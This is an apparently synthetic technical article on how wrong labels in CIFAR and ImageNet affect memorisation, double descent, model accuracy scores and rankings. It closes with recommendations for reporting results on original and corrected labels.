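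*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* says networks memorise human mistakes more easily than synthetic ones, but it counts an image as memorised if the network gives any class a probability above 0.95. That measure doesn't distinguish learning a pattern from memorising a label.

The comparison is weaker on CIFAR-100, where the gap was only 1.2 points and some of CIFAR-100N's "mistakes" are valid labels. For a picture of a man holding a flatfish, for example, the original label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". The gap also depends on the training method. One method designed to limit memorisation late in training did slightly better on CIFAR-10's human mistakes than on the synthetic ones.

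### Double descent

Label noise also changes the curve of test error against network size. In double descent, test error falls as networks grow, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit all its training labels. According to the summary in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), double descent is strong when some training labels are wrong, and the peak gets higher as the share of wrong labels grows.

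A network at the threshold is barely large enough to fit its training labels. To fit a cat labelled "dog", it has to distort its predictions for other images too. A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measured how sharply the loss changes around each training image in CIFAR-100 experiments. The sharpness peaked at the threshold, and the peak was much more pronounced around images with wrong labels. The largest networks still predicted the wrong labels, and did so consistently over a wide area around each image. Test error therefore falls again as networks grow, even though they still memorise the wrong labels.

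Wrong labels also make the training set harder to fit, which shifts the threshold, and with it the peak, to larger networks. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) found this shift on CIFAR-10 with 10% and 20% added noise. Liu and Lu found that stronger weight decay also shifts the threshold to larger networks. A network that is past the peak may therefore be at the peak if the labels or training settings change.

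Double descent can also happen over time, in a single network. Test error falls as the network learns the classes, rises as it fits wrong labels, and falls again if training goes on long enough. To reproduce this, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 0%, 10% and 20% wrong labels. A run of 200 epochs might end while the error is still rising, and so look like plain overfitting. Wrong labels may not be the only cause. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis of linear models in which learning features at different speeds also contributes.

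The evidence for double descent with the original labels is mixed. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* found some on CIFAR-10 with no added noise, and so did the closely related *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024). On MNIST, the later paper reports it only with added noise. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025), which follows networks during training, detected none in the test error without added noise. With added noise, the effect grew as the noise rose from 20% to 60%. CIFAR-10's own wrong labels might cause a small peak, but they make up only a few tenths of a per cent of the labels, which makes them at least 20 times rarer than wrong labels in the mildest noisy setting. Nobody seems to have removed them and checked whether the peak disappears.

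### From added noise to the original labels

These results don't transfer directly to the datasets' original labels. If 0.2% to 0.5% of CIFAR-10's training labels are wrong, the pause in training accuracy would come at 99.5% to 99.8%, where it would be hard to see. Stopping early would also gain little. On MNIST without added noise, Baygorrea and Gomes's network reached its best test accuracy at about epoch 109 and lost only 0.1 points by epoch 200. Label Wave stopped training too soon, when test accuracy was 0.5 points below the best.

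ImageNet has far more wrong labels, but many follow patterns, as the kayaks do. When Beyer and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on all the images, its accuracy on the original labels was 1.0 point lower at 900 epochs than at 270. When they trained it on the cleaned set, the drop was 0.4 points. Wrong labels may have caused part of the decline.

To get split curves on the original data, a researcher can add a tracer by giving random wrong labels to 1% of the training images. The tracer shows when the network starts to memorise isolated mistakes at those settings, but it can't show when the network learns the kayaks.

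### What to record

The noise rate is ambiguous unless the report explains how the experimenter drew the labels. Some experimenters choose each new label from all the classes, so some images get their old label back. On CIFAR-10, "20% noise" then means 18% wrong labels. The difference matters most when every label is replaced. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST image a label from the nine wrong classes, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below guessing, because each label still revealed one class the digit was not. With labels drawn from all ten classes, it was 10.1%. The report should therefore give the share of labels that ended up wrong and describe whether the mistakes are random, follow a fixed mix-up between classes, or come from people.

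It should also say whether the wrong labels stay fixed. Huang and colleagues use "label noise" for labels that flip at random and are redrawn at every step. A network can't memorise a label that keeps changing. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 images with added visual noise, this kind of label noise improved test accuracy, whereas fixed wrong labels usually lower it.

Augmentation, batch size, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and weight decay all affect when memorisation starts. Because batch sizes differ between runs, the number of weight updates measures training time better than the number of epochs. The record of each run should give the last epoch, the epoch whose results the paper reports, and the rule used to choose it. If that rule used test accuracy, the reported score is slightly too high.

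Every curve also needs a note of which images and labels it uses. "Training accuracy" might mean agreement with the noisy labels or with the original ones, and late in training the first rises while the second falls. For CIFAR-N, the "true class" curve relies on CIFAR's original labels, a few of which are wrong. If you save each image's prediction at every epoch, along with its given and original labels, you can redraw all the curves if someone later corrects those labels. For 50,000 images and 200 epochs, that is ten million predictions, or about 10 megabytes at one byte each.

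## What wrong test labels do to scores and rankings

A network loses a mark when it classifies a mislabelled test image correctly, and gains one when it repeats the labellers' mistake. How far this distorts its score depends on how many test labels are wrong and how often the network reproduces them.

### Why wrong labels don't cap the score

Suppose a fraction *r* of the test labels are wrong. Let *a* be the share of rightly labelled images for which the network predicts the original label, and *b* the share of wrongly labelled images for which it does. Then

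original accuracy = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*.

If *b* were zero, no network could score above 1 − *r*. In ReImageNet, the August 2026 re-annotation, *r* is 12.1% for the ImageNet validation set, which would put the limit at 87.9%. Networks have already scored higher than that. CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) lists the model CoCa at 91.00%, or 45,500 of the 50,000 images. Only 43,964 of those 50,000 images have a correct original label, so even if CoCa matched all of the correct labels, it also matched at least 1,536 wrong ones.

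Volkov and colleagues' figures for EVA-02, one of the most accurate supervised classifiers, allow a tighter estimate. They exclude the 1,886 images that show none of the thousand classes. EVA-02 predicts the original label for 91.33% of the other 48,114 images, or 43,942. It predicts a valid label for 42,570 of the correctly labelled images, so it can't have predicted the original label for more of them than that. It must therefore have reproduced at least about 1,370 wrong labels, roughly a third of the 4,150 in this set.

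The images with no valid class add more to scores. Hugging Face's *timm Top-20 ImageNet-1k Models* scores EVA-02 at 90.05% on all 50,000 images, or 45,027 predictions that match the label. At least 1,085 of these matches must come from the 1,886 images that Volkov and colleagues left out, where every label is wrong.

EVA-02 did not train on any of these images, so it can't have memorised their labels, except perhaps for a few images with near-duplicates in the training set. It did learn ImageNet's labelling patterns from the training set, probably including calling kayaks canoes, and repeating those patterns raises its score on the original labels.

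A classifier that always predicted something actually in the picture would score lower. It would be marked wrong on every wrongly labelled image, and when an image had several valid labels, its prediction might not match the original one. If it matched on half of the 15,279 correctly labelled images of this kind, its accuracy on the original labels would be about 73%.

### How often networks reproduce wrong labels

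A third is only a minimum for EVA-02. The earlier results that Kisel and colleagues published for 625 classes allow a direct calculation, because they include the share of images that each model got right under both the old and the new labels. Subtracting this from the model's original accuracy leaves the images on which it matched a label that the annotators had rejected. There were 2,972 images with a wrong original label and at least one valid class. The models' answers on them (in per cent) work out as follows:

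| Model | Original accuracy, all images | Gave the wrong original label | Gave a new label | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2 | 58 | 29 | 13 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | 85.3 | 55 | 28 | 17 |
| DINOv3, nearest training images | 84.2 | 54 | 28 | 18 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 84.1 | 48 | 34 | 18 |
| DINOv3, class names | 81.0 | 44 | 36 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 38 | 38 | 24 |
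| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 30 | 39 | 31 |

EVA-02 and the two EfficientNets are supervised classifiers. SigLIP 2 was trained on captioned images, and Qwen3-VL is a general-purpose model like GPT-4o. EfficientNet-L2's training was meant to make it robust to wrong labels, but it still reproduced more than half of them.

DINOv3, which learns visual features without labels, appears twice because Kisel and colleagues used it in two ways. One version classifies a picture by finding the 11 most similar ImageNet training images and using their labels, and the other compares the picture with the class names. When its answer was one of the two competing ones, the version that used ImageNet's labels chose the wrong original label 65% of the time, and the version that used class names did so 55% of the time. The networks also differed in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the training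 labels pass on some of the mistakes.

Not all of EVA-02's 61% comes from learned labelling habits. GPT-4o was not trained as an ImageNet classifier, yet it gave the wrong original label as often as a new one. Some mistakes are easy for anyone to make when looking at the picture. In other cases the original label may be right and the correction wrong. These are the annotators' first corrections, and at least a quarter of the single-label ones later proved wrong. GPT-4o may also have seen ImageNet pictures and their labels on the web.

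### Scoring with several valid labels

A third of the validation images have more than one corrected label, so the corrected labels need a different scoring rule. Volkov and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches any of the image's valid labels or a synonym of one, such as "laptop" for "notebook". Corrected accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of images with at least one valid label.

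This rule is more lenient than the original, which accepts only one answer per image. Corrected accuracy can therefore be higher than original accuracy even if every original label was right.

Volkov and colleagues also tried accepting only the label of the largest object in each multi-label image. EVA-02's accuracy on these images fell from 91.1% to 58.8%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 77.2% to 51.2%. This rule is too strict because the largest object is often not the obvious subject. A doormat, for example, can fill most of a picture of something else. But the drops show how much a score depends on which labels count as correct.

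Studies also differ in how they treat images that show none of the classes. Volkov and colleagues leave them out. In the earlier study, Kisel and colleagues counted any prediction on them as correct, so every model automatically got 1,345 of the 31,250 images right. Excluding these images would lower GPT-4o's corrected accuracy from 82.4% to 81.6%. In their study of test sets, Northcutt and colleagues also removed images with two valid classes and images on which the workers disagreed. Corrected accuracies from the three studies are therefore not directly comparable.

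### What the corrected labels change

The table shows results on the 48,114 ImageNet images with a valid class. "Clear images" are the 28,685 whose only valid label is the original one. The last column combines single-label and multi-label images whose original label is wrong. All figures are percentages, except the change, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Change | Clear images | Images with a wrong original label |
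|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 | 96.91 | 33.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82 | 90.52 | +0.70 | 96.00 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 | 93.79 | 34.1 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 86.74 | 88.99 | +2.25 | 94.23 | 40.1 |
| DINOv3, nearest training images | 86.49 | 87.69 | +1.20 | 94.08 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 | 80.92 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 | 78.88 | 45.2 |
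| Gemma 4 | 69.48 | 74.87 | +5.39 | 77.23 | 44.7 |

In the study of 625 classes, EVA-02's score fell by only 0.1 points, but its marks changed on 11% of the images. It lost the mark on about 1,800 images and gained it on about 1,770 others. The losses and gains happened to nearly cancel out.

Volkov and colleagues conclude that models which rely less on supervised training are more sensitive to label quality. The totals support this, but most of GPT-5.4's gain probably came from adding missing labels, not from correcting wrong ones. Its score rose by 2,454 images. At least 623 of these are multi-label images where the original label was right and GPT-5.4 named another object in the picture. That minimum assumes GPT-5.4 reproduced no wrong labels, and rises by one for each that the model did reproduce. If it reproduced 30% to 38% of the wrong labels, as Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o did in the earlier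 study, three-quarters to nine-tenths of the gain came from accepting other objects in the picture.

Better labels don't close the gap between the general-purpose models and the supervised classifiers. They shrink EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 from 18.8 points to 13.7, but the lead is 16.0 points on the clear images, where label errors can hardly explain it. Some of the gap may come from the test procedure, in which GPT-5.4 answered in its own words and a program matched each answer to the nearest class name. Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on the original labels was 70.9% with this procedure, but 76.4% when they gave it the full list of classes and matched only the answers that weren't on the list. This 5.5-point difference is about as large as GPT-4o's gain from the new labels.

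The corrected labels change the order only in the middle of the table. EfficientNetV2-XL leads SigLIP 2 by 0.3 points on the original labels and trails by 0.8 on the corrected ones. The lenient rule can't fully explain this reversal, because SigLIP 2 is also ahead on the clear images. EfficientNetV2-XL's original lead must have come from the other images, where it either reproduced more wrong labels or was better at guessing which of several objects was labelled.

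Volkov and colleagues built a strict test without ambiguous images by cropping out 38,628 parts of images, each containing exactly one labelled object. SigLIP 2 scored highest on these crops, with 78.9%, and EVA-02 scored 77.8%. Every model scored at least nine points lower than on whole images. The crops remove some of the surroundings, which supervised classifiers seem to rely on more, so the new ranking may reflect the unusual framing as much as the cleaner labels.

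### Whether smaller networks do better on corrected images

Northcutt and colleagues report a more dramatic change. They compared 34 networks on the ImageNet validation set and found that removing or correcting the wrong labels hardly affected the overall ranking. Then they looked only at the 1,428 images for which workers had chosen a different class. The results for some of the networks (in per cent) were:

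| Network | Original accuracy | Rank | Corrected accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6 | 1 | 66.3 | 29 |
| Xception | 17.7 | 2 | 68.3 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, Keras version | 14.9 | 9 | 66.8 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch version | 13.5 | 20 | 73.7 | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1 | 31 | 59.0 | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5 | 34 | 82.4 | 1 |

NASNet, the best network on the original labels, fell to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that small networks may be less able to learn the patterns in wrong labels, or that researchers may have spent years choosing designs that score well on the original labels, including the wrong ones.

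The way the images were selected is a problem, though, because it relied on a ResNet-50's predictions. Confident learning used those predictions, and an image entered the set only if workers accepted the network's top guess. That ResNet-50 would therefore get every image in the set right, and networks that make similar predictions would do well too.

The details fit this explanation better than the one about size. The ready-trained ResNet-50 networks from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras, have the same design, yet one ranks 2nd on corrected labels and the other 28th. AlexNet, an early and weak network, comes last. ResNet-18 matches fewer of the original labels than even AlexNet does. That would make sense if its predictions were unusually close to those of the network that did the flagging, although the paper doesn't test this. The reversal also disappears when a network gets credit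 for having the right class among its top five guesses.

Northcutt and colleagues go on to ask how common mislabelled images would have to be for ResNet-18 to overtake ResNet-50. They removed correctly labelled images at random, which raises the share of mislabelled ones, *N*, from 2.9%, and report that the two networks cross at 9%. Corrected accuracy at any *N* is

(1 − *N*) × accuracy on the correctly labelled images + *N* × corrected accuracy on the mislabelled ones.

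On ordinary ImageNet images, ResNet-50 leads the smaller network by roughly 6 points (about 76% to 70%). On the 1,428 images, it trails by 8.7 points. If those images make up a share *N* of the test set, the two networks are level when 6 × (1 − *N*) = 8.7 × *N*, which gives an *N* of about 41%. With the Keras version of ResNet-50, *N* is still between 25% and 30%. The 9% figure doesn't seem to follow from the paper's own accuracies, so it isn't a sound rule for choosing a smaller network.

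The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker still. Northcutt and colleagues report that VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 when the share of mislabelled images rises by 5 percentage points. The corrected set has only 18 images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7.

ReImageNet provides a better test because people examined every image, not only those a network had flagged. It has 4,150 images whose original label is wrong but which have at least one valid class. On these, the three supervised classifiers score between 33.6% and 34.8%, a spread that sampling error alone could explain, although their original accuracies range from 87% to 91%. So this comparison shows no sign that stronger supervised classifiers do worse on mislabelled images, but it includes no network as small as ResNet-18.

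Rankings still reverse between types of model. GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 have the lowest overall scores but do best on the mislabelled images, with 44% to 45%. In the study of 625 classes, EVA-02 ranked first of 13 models overall but twelfth on single-label images with a wrong original label. This supports part of what Northcutt and colleagues argued, since high accuracy on the original labels partly comes from learning ImageNet's labelling habits. But the reversal seems to depend on whether a model learned from ImageNet's labels, not on its size.

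The size of this advantage is uncertain, because model suggestions may have influenced the new labels. In the main pass, annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, which was trained in a similar way to SigLIP 2. When annotators rechecked the 2,972 disputed images with GPT-4o's answers among the options, GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 34% to 55%. A model should not be tested on labels it helped to produce unless people have also checked a sample without seeing its predictions.

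### The gaps between leading models

The best scores are now so high that label errors and chance matter more than most differences between models. For CIFAR-10, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) lists Google's ViT-H/14 as the state of the art, at 99.5%. A newer model may have passed it since, but by at most half a point. For ImageNet, the top three models in CodeSOTA's May 2026 ranking are CoCa (91.00%), ViT-G/14 (90.45%) and EVA-02 (90.06%).

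ViT-H/14 scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10, which means 50 of its 10,000 answers are marked wrong. Northcutt and colleagues' workers found 22 mislabelled images in the test set. If ViT-H/14 gives the true class for all 22, then 44% of the answers marked wrong are correct. It probably reproduces some of the wrong labels, since the 13 older networks that Northcutt and colleagues tested each matched between 5 and 10 of the original labels on the 18 corrected images. An improvement from 99.5% to 99.6% is a change of ten images, fewer than the 22 known to be mislabelled.

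Chance also affects a score, because a different set of test images would give a slightly different result. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is 0.14 percentage points for 99.5% accuracy on 10,000 images, and 0.25 points for 91% accuracy on 50,000 images.

These margins are for one model at a time. Two models tested on the same images tend to make many of the same mistakes, so a better comparison counts only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose one CIFAR-10 model makes 50 mistakes and another makes 40, and they share 30. Then 20 images are missed only by the first model and 10 only by the second. The standard error of the difference is about √(20 + 10), or 5.5 images, so the second model's lead of 10 images is just short of the nearly 11 it would need to pass the usual 95% test.

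The same method works for ImageNet. The top two entries in Hugging Face's list are versions of EVA-02 that score 90.054% and 89.946%, a difference of 54 images. That difference would pass the test only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than roughly 760 images. The published scores don't include this number, which is a good reason for researchers to release their predictions for each image.

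CoCa's lead over ViT-G/14 is larger, at 0.55 points or 275 images, and is probably not due to chance, but it could still come from the wrong labels. Since 12.1% of the labels are wrong, CoCa would gain 0.55 points on ViT-G/14 by reproducing 4.6 percentage points more of them. Such a gap is realistic, because EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2-XL differ by about 6 percentage points in the table of reproduced labels. We would need the models' predictions for individual images to determine which one recognises objects better.

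Many test images contribute little or nothing to a comparison between networks. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2022), in *Trivial or Impossible*, tested 11 very different networks on the ImageNet validation set. At most one network was wrong on 46.0% of the images, and at most one was right on another 11.5%. The remaining 42.5%, about 21,000 images, accounted for nearly all the differences between the networks. On those images alone, many pairs of networks that had looked very similar on the full set agreed hardly more than chance would predict.

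Meding and colleagues found that label errors account for only a small share of "impossible" images, the ones that nearly every network gets wrong. However, they used the earlier list, which marks about 6% of labels as wrong, and ReImageNet finds twice as many errors. Repeating their analysis with the new labels would show how many impossible images networks get wrong only because of a bad label.

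### Test sets derived from ImageNet

A common way to check a score is to test the network on a second set of images. On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found accuracies 11 to 14 points lower than on the original validation set. On a similar new test set for CIFAR-10 they were 3 to 15 points lower. The order of the networks hardly changed on either, and a straight line describes the relationship on ImageNet:

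new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

The slope is above one, so better networks lost less accuracy. If networks had merely become tuned to the particular images in the old test set, newer networks should have lost more. BAAI, the Beijing institute that developed EVA-02, reports that it scores 90.0% on the original validation set and 82.4% on ImageNetV2, above the 79.7% given by the formula.

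A stable ranking on ImageNetV2 doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless. ImageNetV2's labels come from the same procedure as ImageNet's, so a network that has learned patterns in how ImageNet was labelled may score higher on both test sets.

Some other test sets reuse the validation images directly. ImageNet-C, for example, adds blur, visual noise and other damage to the original photographs and keeps their labels, so it inherits every wrong one. Others use new pictures with ImageNet's classes. Volkov and colleagues applied the method behind their ImageNetV2 estimate to five more of these, again using the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agree:

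| Test set | Images | Images on which both models agree | Conflict with the label (%) | Shared answers wrong on ImageNet (%) | Estimated wrong labels | Share of the whole set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 436 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.8 | 2.6 | 433 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 456 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 33,120 | 13.4 | 4.7 | 2,861 | 5.6 |
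| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 436 | 2.3 |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 10,444 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 293 | 2.2 |

The estimate is even less certain to be a lower bound for several of the other sets than for ImageNetV2, because their makers chose pictures that would be difficult. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier network got wrong, ImageNet-R of paintings, toys and other depictions, and ImageNet-Sketch of drawings. In ReImageNet, GPT-5.4 scores 2.3 points lower on single-label images that show a toy or drawing, and SigLIP 2 scores 3.8 points lower. So some of the conflicts in ImageNet-Sketch are probably the models' mistakes, and the true number of wrong labels could be below 2,861.

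Volkov and colleagues also conclude that these test sets amplify ImageNet's errors, because the conflict rates are 1.7 to 5.8 times the rates on ImageNet. But they use corrected labels for ImageNet and uncorrected labels for the other test sets, so higher rates are to be expected. A fair comparison would measure how often the two models' shared answers conflict with ImageNet's original labels. The estimates for the derived sets, at 1.5% to 5.8% of all images, are below the 12.1% found in the original validation set, though they cover only images on which the two models agree.

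Estimates of label error are most useful for interpreting small differences in accuracy. A one-point lead on ImageNetV2 is 100 images, while the set may have more than 400 wrong labels. A large drop is safer to interpret. If a network loses 30 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a label error rate of 6% can explain only a small part of the drop.

### Reporting a result

A report should still include accuracy on the original labels for all 50,000 images, because it is the only figure readers can compare with older work. It should also give accuracy on corrected labels and identify the label set by name and by date or version number, since ReImageNet is still changing. Finally, it should explain how images with several valid labels, images with none, and synonyms were scored.

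Accuracy under the original and corrected labels should be compared on the same images. EVA-02 scores 90.05% on the full validation set with the original labels and 91.38% with ReImageNet's labels, but the second score leaves out 1,886 images with no valid class. Leaving them out accounts for nearly all of the 1.3-point difference, since the corrected labels raise accuracy by 0.05 points on the remaining images.

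Accuracy on the 28,685 clear images is worth adding, because neither wrong labels nor the lenient scoring rule can raise or lower it much. These images are easier than average, so the figure is no substitute for the overall score, but it is good for comparing models. EVA-02 gets 96.9% of them right and still misses nearly 900. For EVA-02, a report might read:

Accuracy with the original labels is 90.05% on all 50,000 validation images. On the 48,114 images with a valid class in ReImageNet (August 2026), it is 91.33% with the original labels and 91.38% with the new ones. Any valid label counts as correct, and synonyms count as the same class. Accuracy is 96.91% on the 28,685 images whose only valid label is the original one.

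Reports on a supervised classifier should also include the share of wrong labels that it reproduced. This is easy to calculate from its predictions and shows how much of the score depends on patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. For a general-purpose model, the prompt and the method of matching its answers to classes matter just as much, as the two results for GPT-4o show.

When two models have close scores, a report comparing them should give the number of images that each model got right and the other got wrong, and repeat the comparison on the corrected labels. If the order changes, it is fair to conclude that the test can't show which model is better. On CIFAR-10, a model with 99.5% accuracy makes only about 50 mistakes, so its developers can look at every one and publish the list. They should also check the few dozen images already known to have doubtful labels, because when the model's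 answer matches a wrong label, the test counts it as correct.
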